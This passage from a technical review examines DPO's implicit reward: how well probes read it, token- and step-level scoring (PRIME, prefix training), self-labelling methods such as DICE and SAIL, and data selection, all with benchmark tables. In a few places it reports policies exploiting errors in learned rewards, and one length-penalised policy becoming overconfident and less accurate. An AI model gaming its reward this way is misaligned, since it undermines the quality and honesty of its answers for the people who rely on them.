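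If DPO only shifted the states, a probe should find preferences about as easily after training as before. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, using three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that they trained on UltraFeedback with six methods. For each pair of responses, they subtracted the state at the end of the rejected response from the state at the end of the chosen one, then trained a linear classifier to recognize the direction of the difference.

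The table compares how well the classifier worked with the models' scores on MT-Bench, where another language model grades written answers out of 10.

| Training | MT-Bench, Llama-3.2-3B | MT-Bench, Qwen3-4B | Probe's accuracy relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.33 | 7.35 | |
| DPO | 6.45 | 7.39 | Lower |
| KTO | 6.31 | 7.28 | Higher |
| SimPO | 6.62 | 7.33 | About the same |
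| ORPO | 2.12 | 5.41 | Lower |

Preferences became harder to read from the states after DPO, although the policies' answers were at least as good. After KTO they became easier to read, but the answers were no better. With 80 graded turns per model, differences of 0.1 mean little, but the answer scores clearly don't follow the probe results. ORPO is a different case because its training badly damaged both models.

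The researchers attribute DPO's result to a rotation of features shared by the starting and trained models. They think this rotation interferes with preference information already present after instruction tuning, but the explanation is tentative. The effect also depends on the model, since they did not find the same loss in SmolLM3, the third model.

The loss of readable preference information may not matter much if developers later train an explicit reward model from the DPO policy. Malik and colleagues' reward models were about equally accurate whether they started from the DPO policy or the SFT model, so either training recovered what DPO had made harder to read, or there was little to recover.

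Neither study measures the log-ratio's accuracy on the same pairs. No one appears to have compared a linear probe on a single frozen DPO policy's states, the policy's answer to a yes/no question and its log-ratio on the same unfamiliar responses. That comparison would show directly how much preference information the implicit reward misses.

### Whether the policy uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that it affects what the model writes. For example, before DPO, a probe on GPT-2 medium's states separated toxic from harmless comments with 94% accuracy, but the model still wrote toxic text.

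To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change it and see what happens. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction, toxicity fell. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test on a model's choices between pairs of tasks. Adding a preference vector to one task's states and subtracting it from the other's controlled which task the model chose, even when one was harmful and the other benign. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

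The probe generalized best at layer 32, but steering with the vector worked best at layer 23 and had little effect outside layers 17 to 26. Probe accuracy alone would therefore not have identified the layer where the vector had the most influence. The preferences studied were the model's own choices between tasks, not its predictions of which response a person would prefer.

The same kind of test would work for an implicit reward. Researchers could remove the direction a probe found from a DPO policy's hidden states and measure whether the policy's log-ratios then rank fewer held-out pairs correctly. If accuracy didn't change, the implicit reward would not depend on that direction, even if the probe had performed well.

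## Scoring the steps and tokens of a response

An explicit reward model usually gives one number for a finished response, which doesn't show where a long solution went wrong. The implicit reward, as noted earlier, splits into one term per token:

r(x, y) = Σₜ β log( π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Adding the terms for the tokens in a reasoning step gives a score for that step. Training on preferences between whole responses therefore gives a score for every token and step without extra labels, but these scores may not be accurate.

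### A four-token example

In the earlier question about the capital of Australia, the response is either "The capital is Canberra" or "The capital is Sydney". Suppose a correct answer has a true reward of 2, any other answer has 0, and β is 1. The reference model has a 50% chance of ending with the correct answer before it writes anything, and that chance changes with every token.

The value of an unfinished response combines the rewards of all the ways the reference model might finish it:

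V(prefix) = β log E[ exp( r / β ) ], over the reference model's completions of the prefix

In this example, a prefix with a chance p of ending correctly has a value of log(1 + 6.39p). The starting value is 1.434.

| | The | capital | is | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a correct answer after this token | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
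| Value after this token | 1.576 | 1.640 | 1.700 | 2 | 0 |
| Best policy's probability | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Token's implicit reward | 0.142 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.300 | −1.700 |

Each token's implicit reward is the change in value it causes. The four scores add up to 0.566 for the Canberra response and −1.434 for the Sydney response, which gives the expected difference of 2. "Canberra" gets a small reward because the reference model was already likely to write it. The negative reward for "Sydney" cancels all the gains from the earlier tokens.

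### The token score as an advantage

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, proved a general version of this for any reward r that gives points token by token:

β log( π*(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix) ) = r(prefix, token) + V(prefix after the token) − V(prefix before it)

Reinforcement learning researchers call the right-hand side an advantage. It measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point. The average includes the KL penalty. The best policy's own tokens have a positive log-ratio on average, and the penalty cancels this exactly.

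Preferences don't determine how the reward is split among tokens. In the example, the true reward could be 0, 0, 0 and 2 for the four tokens, or the scores in the table. The two versions differ at each token only by a change in value, and these changes add up to the same constant for every response to the prompt. Both versions therefore have the same best policy and predict the same preferences. A positive score also doesn't mean that a token is correct. "The" scores 0.142 only because answers that begin with it more often end correctly.

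Rafailov and colleagues tested whether real training produces sensible token scores. They took a Pythia-2.8B policy trained with DPO on Reddit summaries and altered one summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and "entry level" to "management". The token scores changed at the altered words and hardly anywhere else. The researchers call this evidence qualitative because it rests on a few examples.

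They also showed that the text with the highest reward, after the KL penalty, is the text that is most probable under the best policy. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step of the search raised win rates by 10 to 15 points. Keeping more made the summaries very long and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the reward.

### Rewarding every token during reinforcement learning

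PPO normally gives the explicit reward at the last token, and every earlier token receives only the KL penalty. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) instead trained a DPO policy first and used its log-ratio as the reward at each token. They also added the score of a small explicit reward model at the end to stop responses from becoming very long or very short.

A counting argument illustrates the benefit of scoring individual tokens. If a response has ten tokens with two options each, there are 1,024 possible responses, and finding the best one using only rewards for whole responses might require trying them all. Suppose instead that the token rewards are the exact log probabilities of an ideal policy, and that this policy gives the best response a probability of at least 1/8. A search can then discard bad beginnings and needs at most 16 attempts. Learned token scores are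 never exact, so the real saving is smaller.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of chat answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO, explicit reward at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| Token scores paid at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
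| Token scores paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Token scores paid at the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Token scores at every token, total corrected to the explicit reward | 27.5 | 19.2 |

In the last two rows, giving the same total reward at the end of the response removes most of the gain, while replacing that total with the explicit reward model's makes little difference. The implicit reward therefore helped because it was spread over the response, not because it scored whole responses better than the explicit model did.

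### Training a step scorer on final answers

For mathematics, developers often want a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Collecting labels for every step is expensive. One method, Math-Shepherd, labels steps automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how many reach the correct answer. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 extra samples.

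Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoided this by training the log-ratio on complete solutions labelled right or wrong. They tried DPO and several other losses, including a cross-entropy loss that doesn't need pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y) ) if the final answer is right, and −log σ( −r(x, y) ) if it is wrong

They then take step scores from the token scores. Their justification is that the sum of the token scores up to any point is a kind of average of the implicit reward over the reference model's possible completions, and always lies between the plain average and the maximum. In the four-token example, the sum after "The capital is" is 0.27, while the plain average over completions is −0.03 and the maximum is 0.57.

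This result holds for any two language models, so it resembles the proof that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The result shows that the step scores are consistent with the scorer's ratings of complete solutions, but those ratings could be wrong.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. To test a scorer, they had three models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 problems. The scorer then picked the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. The table shows the average share of correct picks.

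| Scorer | Correct picks (%) |
|---|---|
| One sample, no scorer | 39.1 |
| Log-ratio trained with DPO | 50.4 |
| Log-ratio trained with cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Log-ratio trained with KTO | 45.7 |
| Explicit step scorer, Math-Shepherd method on the same data | 47.8 |
| Best publicly released explicit step scorers | 49.1 |

The DPO version's lead over the explicit step scorers is small for a test of 500 problems, but the Math-Shepherd method needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version of the implicit scorer. Also training the implicit scorer on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve it, although Yuan and colleagues warn that those labels are noisy.

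DPO training made the model better at scoring answers but worse at writing them. It solved only 25.8% of the problems when it wrote the answers itself, down from 45.2% before training. Dropping the reference model did not reduce scoring accuracy, although it did on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The researchers suggest that the starting model was already good at giving sound steps high probabilities. Without further training, selecting answers by its probabilities gave the right one 45.8% of the time.

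### PRIME

A scorer trained once becomes less reliable as reinforcement learning changes the policy, which may learn to exploit its errors. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which keeps training the scorer alongside the policy. Both start as copies of the same SFT model, and a third, frozen copy is the reference model. Each round has four steps:

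1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker marks the final answers right or wrong.
2. The cross-entropy loss updates the scorer on these new solutions.
3. The scorer's log-ratio to the reference model gives a reward for each token.
4. PPO updates the policy using both the token rewards and the checker's verdicts.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved average mathematics performance by 6.9% over reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and needed 2.5 times fewer samples. It beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model on several benchmarks. Qwen's developers had used a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 618,000 examples, whereas PRIME needed no separate reward data. Cui and colleagues report that updating the scorer during training was essential.

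PRIME needs tasks with a right or wrong outcome. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes a version for agents. This version learns from preferences between whole attempts at the same task and scores each action, using the policy from before the latest update as its reference model.

Reinforcement learning usually judges a step by the sum of the rewards that follow it, so small errors in the scores accumulate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method that avoids this sum. PURE gives every step up to the worst one the worst step's score, and ignores the steps after it.

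### Prefix-value learning

The 2026 paper *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* attributes unreliable token scores to training that constrains only their sum. Suppose every correct answer in the training data begins with "The" and every wrong one with "I". A policy could fit all the labels by raising the probability of "The" and lowering that of "I", while giving "Canberra" and "Sydney" scores of zero. It would rank similar answers correctly but locate the error in the wrong word. Labels for every possible response would fully determine the token scores, but real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of those responses.

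The paper's remedy is to train on every prefix (the response up to a given token):

score(t) = (β / t) · (sum of the first t log-ratios)

loss = the average over t of −log σ( score(t) − m ) if the final answer is right, or −log σ( −score(t) − m ) if it is wrong

The margin m pushes the scores of right and wrong solutions apart. Every prefix gets the label of the finished solution, so a prefix of a wrong solution is labeled wrong even if the mistake comes after it. This is reasonable because the label records whether one continuation succeeded, and the labels of many solutions indicate how likely each kind of beginning is to succeed. A token's reward is the change in the summed log-ratio when that token is added.

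The researchers trained scorers from four base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the scorers on choosing the best of 4 to 64 solutions written by the SFT policy whose solutions supplied the training data. They also tested them on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the wrong step in solutions written in a different format. ProcessBench results are F1 scores from 0 to 100. The first two columns are averages over the four models.

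| Scorer | Best-of-N accuracy (%) | ProcessBench | ProcessBench, Qwen3-0.6B | ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio trained with DPO | 25.2 | 32.4 | 27.8 | 42.4 |
| Log-ratio trained with cross-entropy | 25.1 | 31.4 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| Q-RM, an explicit scorer | 25.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 45.3 |
| Prefix-trained log-ratio | 26.1 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 45.6 |

All four scorers chose complete solutions about equally well. The two trained on whole responses were much worse at finding errors, and prefix training closed that gap. Prefix training helped by over 11 points for the smallest model but only about 3 for the largest, so the problem may matter less at the scale developers normally use.

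The prefix-trained scorer also improved reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 33.5% after training on final answers alone, 34.4% with PRIME and 36.3% with the prefix-trained scorer. The average rose to 37.7% when training also updated probable tokens that the policy had not sampled. With Qwen3-0.6B, adding token scores from a DPO-trained model lowered the average from 14.5% with final answers alone to 14.0%, so unreliable token scores can reduce accuracy.

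Even the improved scores predict little about single tokens. The researchers took 2,500 possible next tokens in partly written solutions and had the policy finish the solution once from each. The correlation between a token's score and whether the solution succeeded was only 0.02. The total score of the prefix was more predictive, ranking a successful solution above an unsuccessful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One sampled ending is a noisy measure of a token's worth, but the result is a reason to treat token scores as a rough training signal rather than a way to locate mistakes in a solution.

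### Whether the training data must resemble the policy's outputs

A scorer used to choose between complete solutions doesn't have to be trained on data from the policy it scores. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but it also helped other models. When it chose among 64 solutions, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 28.8% for a weaker Mistral model and from 63.2% to 72.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing half of the training solutions with ones from a base model lowered average accuracy by only half a point. Adding chat or coding prompts didn't help, so the subject seems to matter more than which model wrote the solutions.

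Finding the wrong step seems to depend more on familiar data. The scorers trained on whole responses did as well as the explicit scorer on solutions from their own SFT policy, but fell behind it on ProcessBench. That would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards depend on exact wording. But ProcessBench changes both the format of the solutions and the task, so some of the drop may occur because finding errors is harder than choosing an answer. Testing the scorers on wrong steps in the SFT policy's format would separate the effect of format from the effect of task. Prefix training improved the results without new data, so the training target matters as well.

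The case for training the scorer on fresh data is strongest in reinforcement learning, because the policy's outputs keep changing. PRIME concluded that the scorer must keep learning, but the 2026 experiments complicate that conclusion. With Llama 3.2 1B, simply retraining the prefix scorer on the latest solutions pushed its accuracy towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen scorer. The new data was badly unbalanced, because the policy solved easy problems almost every time and hard ones almost never.

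The cross-entropy loss handles such problems poorly because it pushes the reward for every right answer above zero, but the implicit reward can't be positive for all of the reference model's responses to a prompt. The researchers fixed this by shifting the loss's threshold according to the policy's success rate on each problem and giving more weight to the rarer outcome. With both changes, updating the scorer worked better than freezing it.

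## Training a model on preferences labelled by its own implicit reward

PRIME's scorer can keep learning because a checker marks every final answer right or wrong. Most chat prompts have no checker, so new labels have to come from people, from another model, or from the policy itself. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a DPO policy could usefully label its own responses. Chen and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with a method called DICE. (This is Chen and Liu's group, not the one that measured how policies rank responses by probability.)

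### The DICE procedure

DICE starts from a policy that has already been through DPO, and from the SFT model that served as its reference. Each round has six steps:

1. The latest policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The developer scores every response by the log-ratio between the latest policy and the one before it. In the first round, these are the DPO policy and the SFT model.
3. A penalty lowers the score of long responses.
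4. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The other 14 drop out.
5. The developer mixes these new pairs with some pairs from the original dataset.
6. DPO runs on the mixture, with the latest policy as both starting point and reference model.

The score after step 3 is

score(x, y) = β log( π_latest(y | x) / π_previous(y | x) ) − α · (number of characters in y)

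Chen and colleagues ran two rounds, each with 9,600 pairs and 300 weight updates. The original pairs come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, although Chen and colleagues call them human preference data.

The penalty matters because the plain implicit reward strongly favours long answers. In the first round with Zephyr-7B-beta, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to annotators who like long answers. The log-ratio probably contributes too, because a policy's own tokens have a positive log-ratio on average, so a longer response tends to have a higher total. At 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer totals 5 and a 400-token answer totals 20.

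The value of α comes from a search for the one that brings the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses closest together. The search doesn't use answer quality. For Zephyr, α was 0.023, which changed the length gap from 1,031 characters to −21.

### Results and ablations

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. Before the first round, Zephyr scored 12.7 and the Llama 3 8B policy 18.2.

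| Method | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| The same, with a new reference model each round | 13.4 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| New pairs, labelled by prompting the policy as a judge | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

DICE gained 8.0 points with Zephyr and 9.4 with Llama 3, far more than any of the alternatives. Chen and colleagues chose β and the share of original pairs based on AlpacaEval 2 results, which somewhat inflates these gains. When they checked on Arena-Hard, the same share of original pairs was best, and DICE raised the score from 10.2 to 18.5 for Zephyr and from 22.3 to 39.1 for Llama 3.

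Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from. These are first-round results for Zephyr.

| Length penalty α | Win rate, new pairs only | Average length | Win rate, half original pairs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 2,570 | 15.9 | 2,600 |
| 0.023 | 18.9 | 2,109 | 19.0 | 1,848 |
| 0.046 | 14.4 | 876 | 14.9 | 1,185 |

With no length penalty and no original pairs, the implicit reward's labels improved the length-controlled win rate by only 0.6 points. The raw win rate rose from 10.7 to 15.4, so much of the apparent progress came from longer answers. Adding the length penalty to the labels contributed another 5.6 points. Most of the measured gain therefore depends on the penalty, which isn't part of the implicit reward, although the penalty would be useless without a reward to rank responses of similar length. Putting a length penalty in the DPO loss instead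 of the labels gave at most 16.3.

Mixing in the original pairs helped less, and how much it helped depended on the model. Zephyr scored highest (20.7) with half original pairs, compared with 18.9 with none. Llama 3 scored highest (27.6) with 10% original pairs, only slightly above its 26.9 with none, and larger shares lowered its score. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes better responses and so needs less of the original data.

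Other objectives also benefited from the new pairs, though KTO gained only one point. PPO with the implicit reward gained 0.6 points without much tuning.

### What a policy can learn from its own labels

Self-labelling adds no new human judgments, so it is worth asking what an ideal version would do. Let π₀ be the SFT model and suppose DPO has fitted a reward r exactly. The policy π₁ is then proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). The next round uses the same r to label responses, but takes π₁ as the reference model. Its best policy is

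π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( 2 · r(x, y) / β )

A round of self-labelling after DPO gives the policy that DPO would have produced in a single round with half the β. Three rounds are equivalent to one round with a third of the β, and so on. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a round of self-labelling after DPO at β = 1 raises the probability of the best response, C, from 0.34 to 0.66.

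In the ideal case, running more DPO on the original pairs with a new reference model gives the same result as self-labelling, because the original labels reflect the same r. In Zephyr's first round, this baseline scored 13.4 and self-labelling without a penalty scored 13.3. The formula predicts this agreement, though it may be a coincidence.

The same step amplifies mistakes. In the earlier example, the policy was trained on no comparisons involving C and answered C 80% of the time. Its implicit reward puts C far above A and B, so after one ideal round of self-labelling the policy answers C more than 99% of the time. An explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons might also overrate C, but it could just as easily rank C below B, and its labels would then make the policy answer C less often.

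Chen and colleagues also argue that their method can correct bad responses that a fixed dataset might never contain. If the policy gives such a response a high probability, sampling from the policy will produce it, and training can then lower its probability. But this requires a label that marks the response as bad, and the implicit reward is least likely to provide one when the policy's own error made the response probable.

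Real self-labelling also departs from this ideal, because each new pair has only one hard label and all responses share the same weights.

### Are the implicit reward's labels better than an explicit model's?

Chen and colleagues tested the labels directly on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, with GPT-4o as the standard. They compared three rewards:

- Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs.
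- An explicit reward model agreed on 62.4%. It started from the same SFT model and trained on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.
- A public explicit model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%.

With 500 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the 7.4-point lead over the matched explicit model is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of pairs is a bigger worry. Chen and colleagues took them from the dataset DICE built in its first round, which holds the best and worst of 16 responses according to the length-penalized implicit reward. Any scorer does better than usual on the pairs it is most sure about, and the explicit models were tested on pairs that another scorer had picked, so the test probably exaggerates the implicit reward's lead. A fairer test would use each reward to pick its own best and worst response, then have GPT-4o judge both choices.

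Lin and colleagues found explicit rewards more accurate than implicit ones on unfamiliar data, but got the opposite result when they trained policies on labels from each. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds in which the policy wrote new responses and either the explicit or the implicit reward labelled them. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent.

| Labels from | Instruction-tuned model | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
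|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

The explicit labels added 3.8 points over two rounds and the implicit ones 1.0. Several things differ from DICE:

- **Prompts.** Lin and colleagues switched to a new set of prompts for the later rounds, while DICE kept prompts from the dataset on which its policy had trained. Implicit rewards had done worse than explicit ones under prompt shift.
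- **Model.** In their accuracy tests, the explicit reward's lead on outside data was largest for Gemma-2B.
- **Refinements.** They apparently labelled with the plain log-ratio, with no length penalty. DICE without its penalty or its original pairs gained 0.6 points, which is close to their 1.0.
- **Measure.** They compared the policies that resulted. Chen and colleagues compared only the labels, and never trained a policy on the explicit model's labels.

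The results conflict less than they seem to, because the implicit reward may well score a policy's answers to familiar prompts accurately and still be a poor source of labels for a small model on new prompts.

A newer experiment favours the explicit reward. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) used a reward model built on Mistral-7B in place of human preferences, so the correct answer to every comparison was known. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same Pythia model on the same labels. For each test prompt, they sampled between 2 and 16 responses and checked how often the explicit reward and the policy's implicit reward identified the best and the worst. The explicit reward was more accurate at every number of samples.

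They attribute the difference to the implicit reward's greater flexibility. When they flipped the training labels at random, the implicit reward could memorize them, while the explicit reward stayed at chance. Because the implicit reward can memorize noise, it will also learn labelling errors.

Two features of the experiment help the explicit reward model. The model that stands in for human preferences is itself an explicit reward model, so the explicit learner has the same form as the model it is learning to match. Both learners also used the same learning rate, although earlier comparisons found that each kind of reward needs its own settings.

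### Prompted judges and SAIL

A policy can also label its own responses by reading and scoring them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) prompted the model to judge its own responses, then trained it on the results with DPO. This requires a model that follows the judging instructions well, which small models often don't. The scores are also coarse. In Chen and colleagues' version of the baseline, the judge gives 0 to 5 points, so many good answers get the same score, whereas log-ratios almost never tie.

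*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares label sources over three rounds, starting from Mistral-7B. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

| Labels from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy as a prompted judge | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| The policy's implicit reward | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
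| Skywork-Reward, an external explicit model | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Both of the policy's own rewards, where they agree | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 |

The implicit reward beat the prompted judge, and the external model beat both, though it had learned from other people's preference data. During training on the judge's labels, the policy's two rewards, implicit and prompted, disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, so at least one of them was a very poor guide to which response was better.

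The method in the last row trains the two rewards to agree and runs DPO only on pairs where they agree. It more than doubled the win rate, but average answer length also doubled, from 953 to 1,941 characters. The length-controlled score is meant to correct for this, but does so imperfectly.

*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) mixes self-labelling into a single DPO run instead of working in rounds. With some probability, a training pair is labelled by the current implicit reward instead of the dataset. The method also adds a term to the gradient, because the policy's weights now influence its training labels. The table shows win rates for three variants against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4.

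| Responses | Labels | Gain over DPO, Qwen1.5-0.5B (points) | Extra training time | Win rate, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Implicit reward | 3.9 | 12% | 36.4% |
| Policy | Implicit reward | 11.6 | 86% | 50.4% |
| Policy | External reward model | 11.4 | 189% | 47.2% |

Plain DPO scored 39.1% with Llama 3 8B. Relabelling old responses did little and made the larger model worse. Most of the improvement came from generating new responses, and the choice of reward used to label them had little effect. Relabelling old responses widened the implicit reward gap on held-out pairs by 0.45, compared with 0.03 for the other variants. The policy's preferences became stronger, but its answers did not improve much.

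Ding and colleagues found that training became unstable and results got worse when self-generated data made up more than 30% of the training data in the second variant, or when the extra gradient term had too large a weight.

### Why the gains stop

In a third round, DICE lost nearly all its gains. Its win rate fell from 20.7% to 14.0% for Zephyr and from 27.6% to 20.6% for Llama 3. With the prompted judge, Llama 3's win rate also fell, from 21.8% to 16.9%. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports improvement over three rounds, but it tested no further rounds and only one setting. Chen and colleagues consider this the same limit because their own rounds begin after an initial round of DPO.

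They suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round is partly to blame. The three-round comparison on Mistral-7B drew a new sample of 4,000 prompts each round, and the implicit reward's labels still helped in round three. This is consistent with their explanation, but results with the prompted judge declined after round one even though it also had new prompts each round.

Compounding errors are the more general explanation. Each round trains on the previous round's mistakes, so the next reward learns them as preferences. Zhang and colleagues show how this depends on label quality. They flipped some of the original labels, trained an explicit reward model on the resulting data, and used it to label new responses in three rounds. The table gives average win rates in percent.

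| Flipped labels | Plain DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

Each round improved the policy when the labels were good or even moderately noisy, but when they were nearly random, each round made it worse, and it ended up well below the SFT model it started from. Training on labels from the model's own implicit reward carries the same risk, and errors are less likely to be caught because the labels don't come from an independent source.

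Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train the explicit reward model once and use its predicted probabilities as soft labels for the original pairs, alongside the hard labels. The method generates no new responses, yet it reached 68.0%, against 63.3% for DPO, and was also the best method at both noise levels. It did worse when a DPO-trained policy supplied the probabilities.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical account of repeated self-labelling. Early rounds make up for a poor starting model, and later rounds approach an error floor that depends only on the difficulty of the problem and the amount of data. The predicted plateau explains why gains shrink, but not a fall like the one in DICE's third round.

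### Selecting pairs by the size of the reward gap

Researchers can also use an implicit reward to select which existing pairs to train on. This is less risky than using it to label pairs, because the original labels stay the same. Two groups have tried this with opposite selection rules.

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the 70% of pairs with the largest implicit reward gap, on the theory that small gaps indicate doubtful labels and accidental features such as length. It then fills up the dataset with self-labelled pairs that also have large gaps. It computes the reward as a weighted average of the log-ratios from the last two rounds (weights 0.7 and 0.3), so that one round's errors don't dominate.

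On AlpacaEval prompts judged by Claude 3, TinyLlama-1.1B beat its SFT model 74.2% of the time when trained with SeRA, 64.5% with iterative DPO and 55.1% with plain DPO. For Mistral-7B, SeRA did slightly worse than iterative DPO with the same amount of data (86.9% against 89.0%), and did better only with far more self-labelled pairs. SeRA's selection of pairs also weakened the link between reward and response length, and its advantage grew when Ko and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels.

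In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap. They compute the gaps with a separate Llama 3 policy already trained with DPO. They argue that small gaps mark hard cases, where the DPO gradient is large. The table shows length-controlled win rates after training a Tulu 3 model on each selection.

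| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selection rule beats random selection by about a point each time. A random tenth of the data does nearly as well as all of it, so most of the saving doesn't depend on the rule. The evidence is weaker for training explicit reward models. Qi and colleagues say that their selection beats the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases on RewardBench, but their results show it ahead in 11 of 20 (55%). On reasoning, it did worse than the full data for every dataset.

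They rank pairs by the signed gap, so pairs that the selector ranks opposite to the label come first. Reward models commonly misrank well over a tenth of preference pairs, so the selected tenth probably consists mainly of these disagreements. The selector will be wrong on some of them, and the label will be wrong on others. That would reconcile the two studies, because training on disagreements can help when the labels are good, while SeRA's rule is safer when many labels are wrong.

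### Correcting length can create other biases

DICE's penalty removes one known bias from the labels. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues found that such a correction can shift optimization toward another bias. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning on an explicit reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to length. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. They explain that cutting length discourages hedging, and that reward models give unhedged answers high scores.

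Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking the trained policy's own answers for such side effects, because a test on fixed pairs can't reveal them. Their experiment used an explicit reward and a stronger kind of optimization than two rounds of DPO, so DICE may not have this problem. But Chen and colleagues measured quality by win rates on two chat benchmarks, which would not isolate a loss of factual accuracy. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly moved in the three-round experiments on Mistral-7B, but they also stayed flat in Lamparth and colleagues' runs while the free-form answers got worse.
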